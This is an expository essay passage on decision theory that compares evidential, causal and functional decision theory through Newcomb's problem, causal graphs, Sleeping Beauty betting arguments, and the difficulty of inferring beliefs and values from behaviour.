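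When the theories disagree, we can use payoffs to show that a particular argument proves too much. A defender of EDT who relies on average wealth in Newcomb's problem has to explain why average wealth doesn't count in Weatherson's game. But comparing payoffs can't show which theory is correct until we decide whose payoffs to compare, and Schwarz argues that nobody has a neutral way to decide this. Ahmed would group people by the information they have when they choose, Schwarz by the facts outside their control, and defenders of FDT in a third way.

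Payoffs are more useful to someone who is designing an agent and can specify the problems it will face. Both sides agree that if the designer acts before Newcomb's predictor does, a one-boxer will earn more. But the designer may be able to get the same result without changing the decision rule. Schwarz says that for a world like ours, he would build an agent that follows CDT and cares what happens to others. It would cooperate with its twin, and if it also had enough pride to prefer ruin to giving in, it would refuse to pay a blackmailer. It would do as well as Fiona in both situations because of its values, so its success wouldn't show that its decision rule was better.

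## Whether rival rules differ only in their causal beliefs

Payoffs couldn't settle the dispute between EDT and CDT because the two sides disagree about what an outcome depends on. This seems to be a disagreement about causes, and beliefs about causes are part of the world model. Perhaps Eve and Carl apply the same decision rule to different causal beliefs. If so, at least one of them has a false belief, as Ana did, and better information could correct it.

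### Observing an act and intervening on it

A *causal graph* shows what someone takes to cause what. Each variable, such as the agent's choice, appears once, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effects. In Newcomb's problem, the choice comes too late to affect the prediction, and the agent doesn't know the prediction when she chooses. The two match because they have a common cause, such as her disposition to take one box or both:

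Choice ← Disposition → Prediction → Contents of the opaque box

The *Causal Markov Condition* is the main assumption that connects these graphs with probabilities. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* explains that the condition requires two variables to be independent unless one causes the other, they share a common cause, or we already know about something they both cause. The choice and the contents of the box share a common cause, so the choice can be evidence about the contents.

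A correlation of this kind disappears when somebody intervenes. Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, imagines that people who take a certain substance get a disease less often, but only because health-conscious people both take it and exercise. If we see someone take the substance, we can infer that she probably exercises. In a controlled experiment, researchers pay some people to take it, so taking it no longer tells us anything about their habits. The payment is an intervention, like those marked "do" in the formulas for CDT and FDT. In the graph, an intervention on the choice removes the arrow that leads into it:

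Choice (set from outside)  Disposition → Prediction → Contents of the opaque box

Suppose half of the players in Newcomb's problem are disposed to take one box, and the predictor is right 99% of the time about both kinds of player. An onlooker who sees someone take only the opaque box should be 99% confident that it is full. But if someone else picks a player at random and forces her to take only the opaque box, the onlooker should be only 50% confident that it is full.

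### One formula for everyone

Clark Glymour and Christopher Meek used this distinction in 1994 to reinterpret the whole dispute. According to Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, much of the debate is misplaced, because it turns on whether the agent should condition on an event or on an action that brings the event about. They would have everyone use EDT's formula,

EU(*A*) = Σ P(*O* given *E*) × U(*O*),

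where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *O*. Someone who sees her choice as an ordinary event puts the act itself in place of *E*. Someone who sees it as an intervention puts the intervention there. With the figures above, the formula gives:

| What the agent conditions on | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| The act | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| An intervention to perform the act | $500,000 | $501,000 |

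Under this proposal, Eve takes one box and Carl takes both because they have different world models. Eve thinks her disposition is still producing her choice while she deliberates, and Carl thinks his decision enters the causal graph from outside.

The predictor's record is evidence about which of them is right. An intervention is independent of the prediction, so if the predictor forecasts one-boxing half the time, she will be right about only half the players who intervene. Even if she is right about everyone else, a 99% success rate means that at most 2% of players intervene. Unless Carl has reason to think he is unusual, he should conclude that he probably isn't intervening.

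Two-boxers can accept this and still take both boxes. As Stern describes in *The Chances of Choices*, they might argue that a choice is genuine only if it is independent of the other factors in the graph, and that standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this argument, Carl should ignore the possibility that he isn't intervening, however likely it is, and decide on the assumption that he is.

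This reply saves two-boxing, but it leaves a dispute that better information, such as a brain scan or a longer record of predictions, could not end. Carl can now agree with Eve about every cause in Newcomb's problem, including the causes of his own act, and still disagree with her about what counts as a choice.

Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extends Glymour and Meek's approach to "exotic" situations, such as those with crystal balls or time travellers. He also recommends using causal graphs to make explicit our causal assumptions in a decision problem and the question we are asking. This is good advice whichever theory is right, because such graphs would have exposed some of the confusion about the smoking lesion much earlier.

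But a shared graph doesn't guarantee a shared answer. In one of Stern's exotic cases, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs:

Smoking → Black lungs → Cancer

An oracle tells someone who would enjoy smoking that her lungs will blacken. Some versions of causal decision theory recommend not smoking, because her chance of cancer *would* be lower if she didn't smoke. Other versions, including David Lewis's, recommend smoking, because the oracle's news already settles what will happen to her lungs. The versions start from the same causal beliefs, so at least some disagreements between decision theories must come from the rules.

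### Choices that aren't interventions

In a causal graph, an intervention is a cause of the act that is independent of the other causes shown, whereas in everyday speech it means doing something deliberately. Schwarz points out that an agent may face a real decision without having an independent cause of this kind available.

Suppose the agent's disposition completely determines her choice, and the predictor is sometimes wrong only because its view of that disposition is unclear. Then the agent has no influence on her choice from outside the disposition left to condition on. She still has to choose, as does a robot whose program determines everything it does. Many people study decision theory because they want to build such machines, so a theory that requires an undetermined will is of little use to them.

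In another of Schwarz's versions, outside influences do exist, but they are random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles. These sometimes make her take one box, and they qualify as interventions because they are independent of her disposition. But she can't control them, and they don't respond to what she believes or wants, so if she used them to evaluate one-boxing, she would be evaluating how good it would be to have a muscle spasm.

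These examples leave open what an agent should do if she is sure she isn't intervening. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* discusses a bet that Arif Ahmed devised for this situation. The agent must either raise her arm or keep it down. *P* is the claim that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that she keeps it down. She is certain that the past and the laws determine everything she does.

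| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | +$1 | −$10 |

She can't affect yesterday or the laws. The usual versions of CDT therefore recommend raising her arm, which pays $9 more whether or not *P* is true. But if she raises it, *P* is false and she loses $1, whereas if she keeps it down, *P* is true and she wins $1. Ahmed and Kment both think she should keep it down.

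This bet is awkward for Glymour and Meek's proposal as well as for CDT. If CDT were just EDT combined with the belief that one is intervening, Carl would stop following it as soon as he became certain of determinism. Yet the usual versions of CDT still recommend raising his arm, because they hold the past fixed even when he knows that he could not act differently unless the past had been different.

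Kment proposes a rule that responds to this belief. The agent should evaluate her options with EDT assuming that facts outside her influence determine her act, and with CDT assuming that they don't. She should then average the two results, with weights that depend on how likely she thinks each assumption is. In Newcomb's problem, EDT favours one-boxing by $979,000 and CDT favours two-boxing by $1,000. If the EDT and CDT weights are the same for both options, one-boxing has the higher average once EDT's weight exceeds about 0.1%. So a small change in what the agent believes about determinism could change her choice. But both Eve and Carl would have to give up their present rules to follow Kment's.

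### Acting on a correlation without a cause

Glymour and Meek's formula can give an answer that no causal theorist would accept, even when the agent is certain that she is intervening. The problem arises when she knows what causes what but is unsure of the chances. Stern's *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) raised this objection, and Schwarz worked it out numerically.

Suppose a woman finds smoking slightly unpleasant and is certain that it has no effect on cancer. She has two hypotheses about the chances and a credence of 0.5 in each:

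- On *H1*, the chance that she will intervene to smoke is 0.9, and so is the chance that she will avoid cancer.
- On *H2*, both chances are 0.1.

On either hypothesis, deciding to smoke and avoiding cancer are independent. Her credences nevertheless connect them:

1. Her credence that she will avoid cancer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5.
2. Intervening to smoke would be evidence for *H1*, because *H1* makes it more likely. Her credence in *H1* given this intervention is (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9.
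3. Her credence that she will avoid cancer, given the intervention, is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If she intervenes not to smoke, the same calculation gives 0.18. So the formula recommends that she take up an unpleasant habit to protect her health, although she is certain that the habit won't do so.

The woman's credences link two things that she believes to be causally unconnected, but such a link can be reasonable. Stern gives an everyday example. One meteorologist puts the chance of rain in New Orleans at 0.8 and the chance of bad air in Shanghai at 0.8. Another puts both chances at 0.4. One of them is right, and a listener has no idea which. At first, the listener's credence in bad air should be 0.6. If it then rains in New Orleans, the first meteorologist is twice as likely as the second to be right, so the listener's credence in bad air should rise to about 0.67. The rain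 doesn't affect the air in Shanghai, but it is evidence about which meteorologist is right. The woman's decision to smoke is evidence about the chances in the same way.

Stern's solution is to evaluate the act separately under each causal hypothesis *K*, meaning a graph together with its chances, and then average the results using the agent's present credences in the hypotheses. As Schwarz writes it out, the formula is

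EU(*A*) = Σ P(*K*) × Σ P(*O* given do(*A*) and *K*) × U(*O*),

where the first sum runs over the hypotheses and the second over the outcomes. The weight on *H1* now stays at 0.5 whichever act the woman considers. Her chance of avoiding cancer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 either way, and her dislike of smoking decides the matter.

This gives causal theorists the answer they want, but Eve and Carl no longer use the same formula. Eve lets each act change her credence in the hypotheses, while Carl holds those credences fixed. If both had the woman's beliefs and were certain they were intervening, Eve would smoke and Carl wouldn't, so they would disagree about the rule in the ordinary sense.

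Stern has since tried to rescue the original formula. Suppose *H1* and *H2* both gave the woman a 0.5 chance of deciding to smoke. Her decision would then be no evidence for either hypothesis, and her credence that she will avoid cancer would stay at 0.5. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern argues that the formula gives the causal answer if the chances never favour one option over another before the agent decides. He finds some appeal in the idea that a choice isn't fully ours if the chances already favour it. But he acknowledges that genes, upbringing and personality incline people towards some options, and he doesn't claim to have shown that the chances of real choices are equal. The requirement seems too strict to me for ordinary choices, because a heavy smoker who is offered a cigarette still has a choice even though she is very likely to accept it.

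Another of Stern's examples involves evidence about an effect of the act. An oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking during pregnancy can cause this, and so can a genetic condition. An underweight baby is more likely to survive if the cause was smoking. The woman would find smoking a bit unpleasant, and she knows that it can't change the baby's genes:

Smoking → Low birth weight ← Genetic condition

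Suppose one baby in ten has the condition and all of these babies are underweight, while half of the other babies are underweight if their mothers smoke and a tenth if they don't. For a mother who knows that her baby will be underweight, the chance that it has the condition is about 18% if she smokes and 53% if she doesn't. This is true even if her decision is an intervention, because the Causal Markov Condition allows two causes to be correlated once we know about their common effect. Glymour and Meek's formula can therefore recommend smoking as a way to get good news about the baby's genes. Someone could dismiss this example as too strange to count because such reliable foreknowledge is rare, but the uncertainty about chances in the previous example is much harder to dismiss.

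### Whether the graphs are needed

Schwarz initially concluded that causal theorists could use Stern's averaging formula without interventions. In Newcomb's problem, they would treat "the box is full" and "the box is empty" as separate causal hypotheses. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more under each hypothesis, so the formula favors it even if the agent conditions on her ordinary act. This is roughly the version of CDT that David Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed in the early 1980s, with causal graphs filling in the details.

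A conversation with Stern made Schwarz less confident. He explains in *IDT again* that under a hypothesis on which the box is certainly full, its contents can't vary with the prediction. The arrow from the prediction to the contents then represents no dependence, and causal modellers normally forbid such arrows. For the arrow to represent a dependence, the agent needs one hypothesis that covers both full and empty boxes. She must then rely on her choice being an intervention, but she should be confident that the predictor has foreseen whatever she decides. So even Stern's formula seems to recommend one-boxing. The conversation left Schwarz doubtful that a decision theory can be based on causal graphs.

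This doubt applies more to the standard rules for drawing graphs than to CDT. Lewis's version of CDT can still treat a full box and an empty box as different possibilities and hold the agent's credence in each fixed. But its causal answer then comes from how it divides up the possibilities, and that division is part of how the agent uses her beliefs.

### Causal arguments for one-boxing

If beliefs about causes don't determine which theory someone follows, they also needn't determine how many boxes a causal theorist takes. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn argued in 2012 that followers of CDT should take only one. Ordinary models of a decision leave out the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions as causes of what she does. Spohn puts them into the model, so that the agent can reflect on how her decision situation leads to her act. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor responds to the same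 situation:

Act ← Decision situation → Prediction → Contents of the opaque box

If the agent asks which decision situation would be best to be in, causal reasoning favours one that leads her to one-box, because that situation also causes the predictor to fill the box. Carl and Spohn can agree on this graph, but Carl will object that when he faces the boxes, his decision can't change the state the predictor examined, because that state is in the past. Spohn's argument therefore depends on letting the agent evaluate the source of her act as well as the act itself. The argument is much easier to accept if she decides before the prediction than if she first thinks about the problem in front of the boxes.

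FDT also evaluates something further back than the act, so some people have been tempted to read it as CDT with different *conditionals*, claims of the form "if I did this, that would happen". Followers of CDT usually hold the past fixed when they assess such claims. Someone could instead accept a *backtracking* conditional, such as "if I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the box would be full". If Fiona accepted such conditionals, she could follow Carl's rule and still take one box, because she would disagree with him about what would happen.

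Schwarz's objections to FDT make this reading hard to maintain. In a backtracking conditional, we suppose only that Fiona acts differently, which is possible, whereas a change in what her decision function returns is not. Schwarz's example of the miserable father is also a problem. To reproduce FDT's recommendation, the father would have to believe that if he stayed childless, he would never have been born. That is a bizarre belief about the effects of staying childless, even for someone who readily accepts backtracking conditionals.

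Different conditionals also can't explain how FDT treats observations. In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she pays $10,000 to anyone she predicts would hand over $100 after tails. Fiona sees that it has landed tails, and the predictor asks her for the $100. Paying has no bearing on how the coin landed, even on a backtracking reading, so if Fiona followed Carl's rule with her own conditionals, she would keep the money. FDT recommends paying because it still counts the case in which the coin landed heads, and before the toss the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Fiona's decision rule therefore differs from Carl's in how it uses what she has learned.

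### Causal claims as statistical beliefs

All of these proposals treat causal beliefs as something the agent has in addition to her probabilities. Some defenders of EDT deny that she needs anything extra. They think the part of a causal graph that matters to a decision is a summary of which variables are independent of each other, conditional on others. They therefore think an agent whose probabilities have the right pattern of independence can choose sensibly without using the concept of a cause.

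Suppose someone takes an umbrella to work whenever the forecast is bad. Her taking an umbrella is correlated with rain, but once she has read the forecast, it is no further evidence of rain, so EDT won't recommend leaving the umbrella at home to prevent rain. In general, if her credences fit the graph and she conditions on every input to her decision, her choice is no further evidence about anything earlier in the graph. Conditioning on the act then gives the same result as intervening on it, so EDT agrees with CDT. This extends the tickle defence from urges to every input to a decision.

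One difficulty is that different graphs can imply the same independences. Low air pressure makes a barometer fall, but the correlation between the two would look the same if the barometer controlled the pressure. The defender of EDT can answer by including the agent's own decision to move the needle:

Decision → Barometer reading ← Air pressure

If the agent expects her decision to reveal the reading but nothing about the pressure, her credences already distinguish this graph from one in which the barometer controls the weather. This is a good answer, but it requires her to assume that her decision is independent of the pressure. That assumption is about her own place in the graph, much like the one Glymour and Meek identified as the real subject of the dispute.

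The agreement between EDT and CDT also fails when the agent can't condition on everything that influences her choice. She may be unable to inspect the part of herself that a predictor has modelled, or she may have a twin who reasons exactly as she does. An evidentialist may then say that her decision "causes" the twin's, meaning only that the right pattern of independence holds. Carl would reject that use of the word, because neither twin affects the other.

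Vassend argues that causal reasoning needs more than one set of probabilities in any case. Suppose a computer has malfunctioned about once every three weeks. Its owner knows nothing about repairs and would probably make it worse by trying to fix it. It seems natural for her to start with a credence of 2/3 that it will work next week, expect this to stay the same if she leaves it alone, and expect it to fall if she interferes. The causal approach allows this by using one set of probabilities for the computer by itself and another for the computer together with her meddling.

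Under EDT, she has a single set of credences, so if she assigns probabilities to her own acts, her credence that the computer will work has to be an average across those acts. If she thinks there is an even chance that she will meddle, and that meddling would reduce the computer's chance of working from 2/3 to 1/3, her overall credence must be 0.5. She therefore has to predict her own act before she can form a view about the computer, which Vassend considers a significant drawback. It looks fairly mild to me, because the computer's record comes from weeks in which she left it alone. She can use that record to set her credence *given* that she leaves it alone, and EDT will then recommend leaving it alone.

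Several of Vassend's reviewers made a more general reply on EDT's behalf. EDT only tells an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility given her evidential probabilities, and how she arrives at those probabilities is her own business. Vassend's response is that this would save EDT by removing what distinguishes it from CDT. In the smoking lesion problem, an agent could work out the chance of cancer if she intervened to smoke and then adopt that figure as her ordinary conditional credence:

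Q(cancer given smoking) = P(cancer given do(smoking))

Here *P* stands for her original probabilities and *Q* for the ones she now uses to decide. She could do the same for not smoking. Smoking would then no longer be bad news, so EDT would recommend it even if she noticed no urge and knew nothing about her desires. The same trick would make EDT recommend taking both of Newcomb's boxes, and agree with CDT on any other problem where CDT gives an answer.

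Vassend presumes that no defender of EDT would accept this as a solution, since one of the theory's historical attractions was that it avoided relying on causes. He concludes that the debate is substantive only if there are limits on how each side may justify its probabilities. Without such limits, we could describe the same smoker as a follower of CDT or as a follower of EDT with specially chosen credences. If she refrained instead, we could blame her decision rule or her failure to choose the right credences, and we would have no reason to prefer either diagnosis.

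## What choices alone can reveal

Vassend's smoker might follow CDT, or EDT with specially chosen credences. She smokes either way, so someone who saw only her choices couldn't tell which. The betting odds a person accepts, which theorists have long used to measure her beliefs, also depend on her decision rule, as the Sleeping Beauty problem shows.

### Sleeping Beauty's bets

Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday and then put her back to sleep. If the coin landed tails, they also wake her on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. Beauty knows all this in advance, but when she wakes she can't tell which day it is. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads? *Halfers* answer 1/2, because she always knew she would wake at least once and so has learned nothing about the coin. *Thirders* answer 1/3, because if the researchers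 repeated the experiment many times, a third of her wakings would follow heads.

Suppose that at each waking, Beauty can take a bet that wins $1 if the coin landed tails and loses $*c* if it landed heads. She is in the same state of mind on both days, so she will make the same choice on both. The highest *c* she should accept depends on her credence and on how many bets she counts. A follower of CDT counts only the bet in front of her, because accepting it has no effect on the other day's bet. A follower of EDT counts both, because accepting now is conclusive evidence that, if the coin landed tails, she accepts on the other day too. Beauty breaks even when:

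- with credence 1/3 and CDT, 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × *c* = 0, so *c* = 2
- with credence 1/2 and EDT, 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × *c* = 0, so *c* = 2
- with credence 1/2 and CDT, 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × *c* = 0, so *c* = 1
- with credence 1/3 and EDT, 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × *c* = 0, so *c* = 4

If Beauty could plan her bets on Sunday, when everyone agrees that her credence in heads should be 1/2, she would count two wins after tails and one loss after heads, so her limit would be 2. By that standard, a halfer who follows CDT is too cautious and a thirder who follows EDT is too bold.

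A bookie can turn either mistake into a certain loss with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that someone would accept one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Hitchcock used the upper half of the following table in 2004 to argue that Beauty's credence should be 1/3. His bookie sleeps and wakes when Beauty does, so he never knows more than she does.

| Beauty's credence and rule | Bet | Heads | Tails |
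|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 with CDT | On Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| | At each waking | +10 | −10, twice |
| | Total | −5 | −5 |
| 1/3 with EDT | On Sunday | +15 | −15 |
| | At each waking | −20 | +5, twice |
| | Total | −5 | −5 |

The person who takes each bet considers it exactly fair, and the bookie could add a penny to make it attractive. But a halfer who follows EDT would refuse the waking bet in the upper half, because she expects to win 10 after heads and lose 20 after tails. Frank Arntzenius had already noticed in 2002 that the argument against halfers depends on CDT. Hitchcock's bets therefore count against combining a credence of 1/2 with CDT, and Beauty could escape them by changing either one.

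In some variants of the Sleeping Beauty problem, changing the agent's beliefs isn't enough to prevent a loss. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2017) describes one in which followers of EDT lose whether they are halfers or thirders, which suggests that the decision rule causes the loss.

A variant can also isolate the belief. David Lewis was a halfer who thought that Beauty should raise her credence in heads to 2/3 when she learns it is Monday. (A halfer gives 1/2 to heads and Monday, 1/4 to tails and Monday, and 1/4 to tails and Tuesday, so ruling out Tuesday leaves heads twice as likely as tails.) Suppose she takes the Sunday bet in the upper half of the table and then, after hearing that it is Monday, takes a bet that wins 10 on heads and loses 20 on tails. She again loses 5 overall, whichever way the coin lands. Because there is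 only one bet after the announcement, EDT and CDT both tell her to accept it, so the fault must lie in how her credences change. *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty* (Draper and Pust, 2008) offers a Dutch book argument for 1/3 that is meant to avoid the doubts about Hitchcock's. But a halfer whose credence stays at 1/2 when she learns it is Monday would refuse Monday's bet.

Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, have a different objection to Hitchcock. They imagine a bet on heads for a coin that has already landed. All the money on the table is real if the coin landed tails, but an undetectable forgery if it landed heads. Your credence in heads should be 1/2, but you would be foolish to accept the bet at any odds, because you can lose only real money and win only fake money. They conclude that bets are a poor guide to credences when a bet's size or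 existence is correlated with the outcome in a way the bettor can't detect. Beauty's Tuesday bet exists only if the coin landed tails, so in their view she could refuse an even bet on heads and still have a credence of 1/2.

This comparison isn't exact, because when Beauty is awake after heads, her bet is real. If her credence is 1/2 and she considers only the bet in front of her, as CDT requires, an even bet on heads looks fair. Bradley and Leitgeb make it look bad by adding the expected loss from the Tuesday bet, as she would if she followed EDT or planned her bets on Sunday. So they still need a premise about the decision rule.

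Schwarz's *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* compares these bets with a game in which two people each decide whether to open a box. Opening is better for each player whatever the other does. But if both open, each has an even chance of winning $60 or paying $80, an average loss of $10, while neither loses anything if both boxes stay closed. If the players are clones who will choose alike, EDT recommends leaving the box closed and CDT recommends opening it. Beauty's Monday and Tuesday wakings resemble the two clones. A halfer who follows CDT can therefore say that her losses come from a familiar feature of CDT and don't show that her credence is irrational. Schwarz has since suggested that in another version of the problem, the right credence might depend on whether we use EDT or CDT to assess ways of updating beliefs. If so, we would have to decide which rule Beauty should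 follow before we could settle what she should believe.

Beauty's choices also depend on her values. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, points out that we can't deduce either her credence or her decision theory from her acts. His own theory uses the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2, Beauty's values, and the fact that she will choose the same way on both days, without using a waking credence. If she wants to maximize her total winnings, her limit is 2, as it was on Sunday. But if she regards her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people and cares about their average winnings, two wins of $1 count as one, and her limit falls to 1.

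Her limit then also depends on whom else she includes in the average. If she includes *n* other people who don't bet, the limit is 2(1 + *n*)/(2 + *n*), so including 98 others raises it to 1.98. Armstrong therefore objects to the Dutch book arguments that Hitchcock and the philosopher R. A. Briggs have given for 1/3. He thinks the arguments rely on hidden assumptions about how much each waking self cares about the other.

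Changing the stakes does not help us tell a thirder who follows CDT from a halfer who follows EDT. In the four combinations above, Beauty's limit is the ratio of her credence in tails to her credence in heads, multiplied by the number of bets she counts after tails. This is 2 × 1 for the thirder with CDT and 1 × 2 for the halfer with EDT. Doubling the prize for tails doubles all four limits, and honouring only one randomly chosen bet after tails halves them, so these two limits stay equal.

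Beauty's choice in Newcomb's problem could help show which decision rule she follows. If she takes both boxes, she probably follows CDT, and a limit of 2 then suggests a credence of 1/3. If she takes one box, she might follow EDT with a credence of 1/2. But she might also follow FDT, and Armstrong describes his own theory as a version of FDT for problems like Sleeping Beauty. In that case, her limit would be 2 whatever her waking credence was. This approach also assumes that she uses the same rule in both problems.

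### What representation theorems assume

*Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* describes decision theory as using two of the three factors in rational action to predict the third. For example, if we know an agent's credences and utilities, we can predict what it will do. *Representation theorems* seem more impressive because they recover both an agent's credences and its utilities from its preferences alone.

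The statistician Leonard Savage published the best-known of these theorems in 1954. Suppose an agent can rank all possible gambles, and its rankings meet certain conditions, such as preferring *A* to *C* whenever it prefers *A* to *B* and *B* to *C*. Savage proved that some pair of a probability function and a utility function then gives a higher expected utility to whichever gamble the agent prefers. He also proved that only one probability function will do, but this doesn't establish that the function describes what the agent really believes.

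But the function is unique only if we assume that the agent ranks gambles by expected utility. The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that the same preferences also fit a different rule with different degrees of belief. Let *P* be Savage's probability function, and define a new measure of belief as

*b*(*S*) = 9 × *P*(*S*) + 1.

This runs from 1 for an impossibility to 10 for a certainty. It doesn't obey the laws of probability even if we divide it by 10, because heads and tails each get 5.5, which adds up to 11. Now suppose the agent ranks acts by

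Σ (*b*(*S*) − 1) × U(*A* and *S*).

Since *b*(*S*) − 1 equals 9 × *P*(*S*), this score is always nine times the expected utility, so the ranking is the same. Ana's credence in a flood was 0.05, so on the new scale her degree of belief is 1.45 in a flood and 9.55 in no flood. Declining insurance scores −100 × 0.45 = −45 and insuring scores −10 × (0.45 + 8.55) = −90, so she still declines.

Using Zynda's particular function seems no more significant than measuring temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, but other alternatives matter in practice. Suppose a householder pays 10 for insurance against a loss of 100, although the chance of a flood is only 0.05. She may wrongly think that the chance is 0.15 and maximise expected utility. Or she may know the true chance and follow a rule that gives small probabilities three times their normal weight. Either way, she compares a cost of 10 with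 0.15 × 100 = 15 and buys the insurance. An accurate flood map might correct the false belief, but if she is following the rule, she already knows the chance it shows.

### When money is worth more in one outcome

Even if we know that someone maximises expected utility, her bets may not reveal her beliefs. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed. She thinks there is a 10% chance that he will recover within a year. She also values extra money more if he recovers, because they could enjoy it together.

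To put numbers on this, suppose that a dollar is worth three times as much to her if he recovers. She considers a bet that wins $1 if he recovers and loses $*c* if he doesn't. She breaks even when

0.1 × 3 × 1 = 0.9 × 1 × *c*,

so she accepts any *c* up to 1/3. Someone with ordinary values would have the same limit if her credence in recovery were 25%, because 0.25 × 1 = 0.75 × 1/3. An onlooker who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to her in both outcomes will overestimate her confidence.

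Savage's theorem involves this assumption, which economists call *state-independent utility*. The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem in letters to Savage, who admitted it was serious but was willing to accept it until someone found a better approach. Some theorists have denied that there is a problem, because the wrong credence, combined with equally wrong utilities, still correctly predicts how the woman will bet. Tsakas replies that we often want to know people's beliefs for other reasons. An investor may ask a property expert about future house prices without caring whether the expert will buy a house. Likewise, to diagnose why the woman turned down a good bet, we would want to know whether she was too pessimistic about her husband or had more use for money in one outcome than in the other.

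### Behaviour that fits opposite values

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider machines that learn what people want by watching them, when those people may not maximise anything. They divide a person into her values and a *planner*, a function that takes values and returns behaviour. The planner includes all her biases and skill at getting what she wants. To make the machine's task as easy as possible, they suppose it already knows what the person would do in every situation.

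Take a man called Felix, who passes a casino on his way home from work. From Monday to Thursday he walks past it. On Fridays he goes in and loses £20 on average. The natural explanation is that he wants money but has poor self-control on Fridays. All the following explanations fit his behaviour equally well:

| What Felix values | How he plans |
|---|---|
| Having money | Well from Monday to Thursday, badly on Fridays |
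| Nothing | He would follow this routine whatever he valued |
| Following this exact routine | He always chooses the best act |
| Avoiding this exact routine | He always chooses the worst act |
| Losing money | Badly from Monday to Thursday, well on Fridays |

Most of these explanations would seem far-fetched to Felix's friends. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations, as scientists usually do, doesn't help. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. In any explanation that fits, applying the planner to the values produces Felix's behaviour, so the explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest description of what he does. The three explanations in the middle of the table need little more than that description. For example, a program can record his routine and assign a value of 1 to each act in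 it and 0 to everything else.

The natural explanation needs further details, such as how weak Felix's self-control is and why it fails only on Fridays. Real people have many biases of different strengths, so a sensible account of a whole person would probably be much longer than the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. They do prove that reversing both the values and the planner adds almost nothing to an explanation's length, provided the programming language can express such a reversal briefly. We therefore can't determine whether Felix wants to have money or to lose it by choosing the simplest explanation. A machine that is supposed to help him might block his bank card on Fridays or drive him to the casino every night, depending on which explanation it accepts.

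The same construction works for beliefs. Suppose we knew Felix's values and wanted to divide his planner into beliefs and a decision rule. We could attribute any beliefs to him and then choose a rule that turns them into his actual routine. He might think that the casino's games favour him on Fridays and respond sensibly to that belief, or he might know the odds and go in anyway.

In a version of the reversal, Ana's credence in a flood is 0.95 instead of 0.05, but her rule multiplies each outcome's value by the probability that it *won't* happen. She values declining insurance at −100 × 0.05 = −5 and still declines. If we tell this Ana that the chance of a flood is 0.2, and she adopts a credence of 0.8, she will buy insurance as the ordinary Ana would. Telling Ana the true chance therefore separates a false belief from a bad rule only if we assume that people who accept a figure come to believe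 it.

No one would seriously propose the backward Ana, but two opposite explanations can both be plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards give her a full house. Only a pair of tens would beat her. Bob is unlikely to have them, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and think from his confidence that he has the tens. The two explanations give her different beliefs and different values, but both lead her to call.

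### What extra information can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that working out what people want is hopeless. People regularly judge what others want and where they are going wrong, and their judgments often agree. This suggests that people share assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and their result implies that people can't have learned them from observation alone.

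The assumptions needn't be as strong as perfect rationality. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) proposes fixing some features of an agent and estimating the rest from its behaviour. For example, we might assume that a doctor wants her patients to recover, and then estimate how biased her beliefs about them are. Our conclusion about her beliefs then depends partly on what we assumed about her values, but at least that assumption is explicit.

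Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show how much a few assumptions can achieve. They consider an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Suppose we know the true probability of a heart attack for each patient, and that the doctor knows it too and minimises the expected cost of her mistakes. She should then treat a patient whenever that probability is at least

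cost of needless treatment / (cost of needless treatment + cost of a missed heart attack).

If a doctor starts treating patients at a 20% chance of a heart attack, she must regard a missed heart attack as four times as bad as needless treatment. The method works only if some cases are uncertain. If every test were conclusive, all doctors who prefer right decisions to wrong ones would act alike, however they weighed the two errors. Laidlaw and Russell also extend the method to doctors who make systematic mistakes, such as ignoring one of the test results, as long as the analyst can describe the possible mistakes well enough.

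But the analyst has to be right about the doctor's beliefs. If she doubles every risk, she estimates a true probability of 20% as 40%. She would then regard a missed heart attack as only one and a half times as bad as needless treatment, and an analyst who didn't know about the doubling would blame her values for the effect of a false belief.

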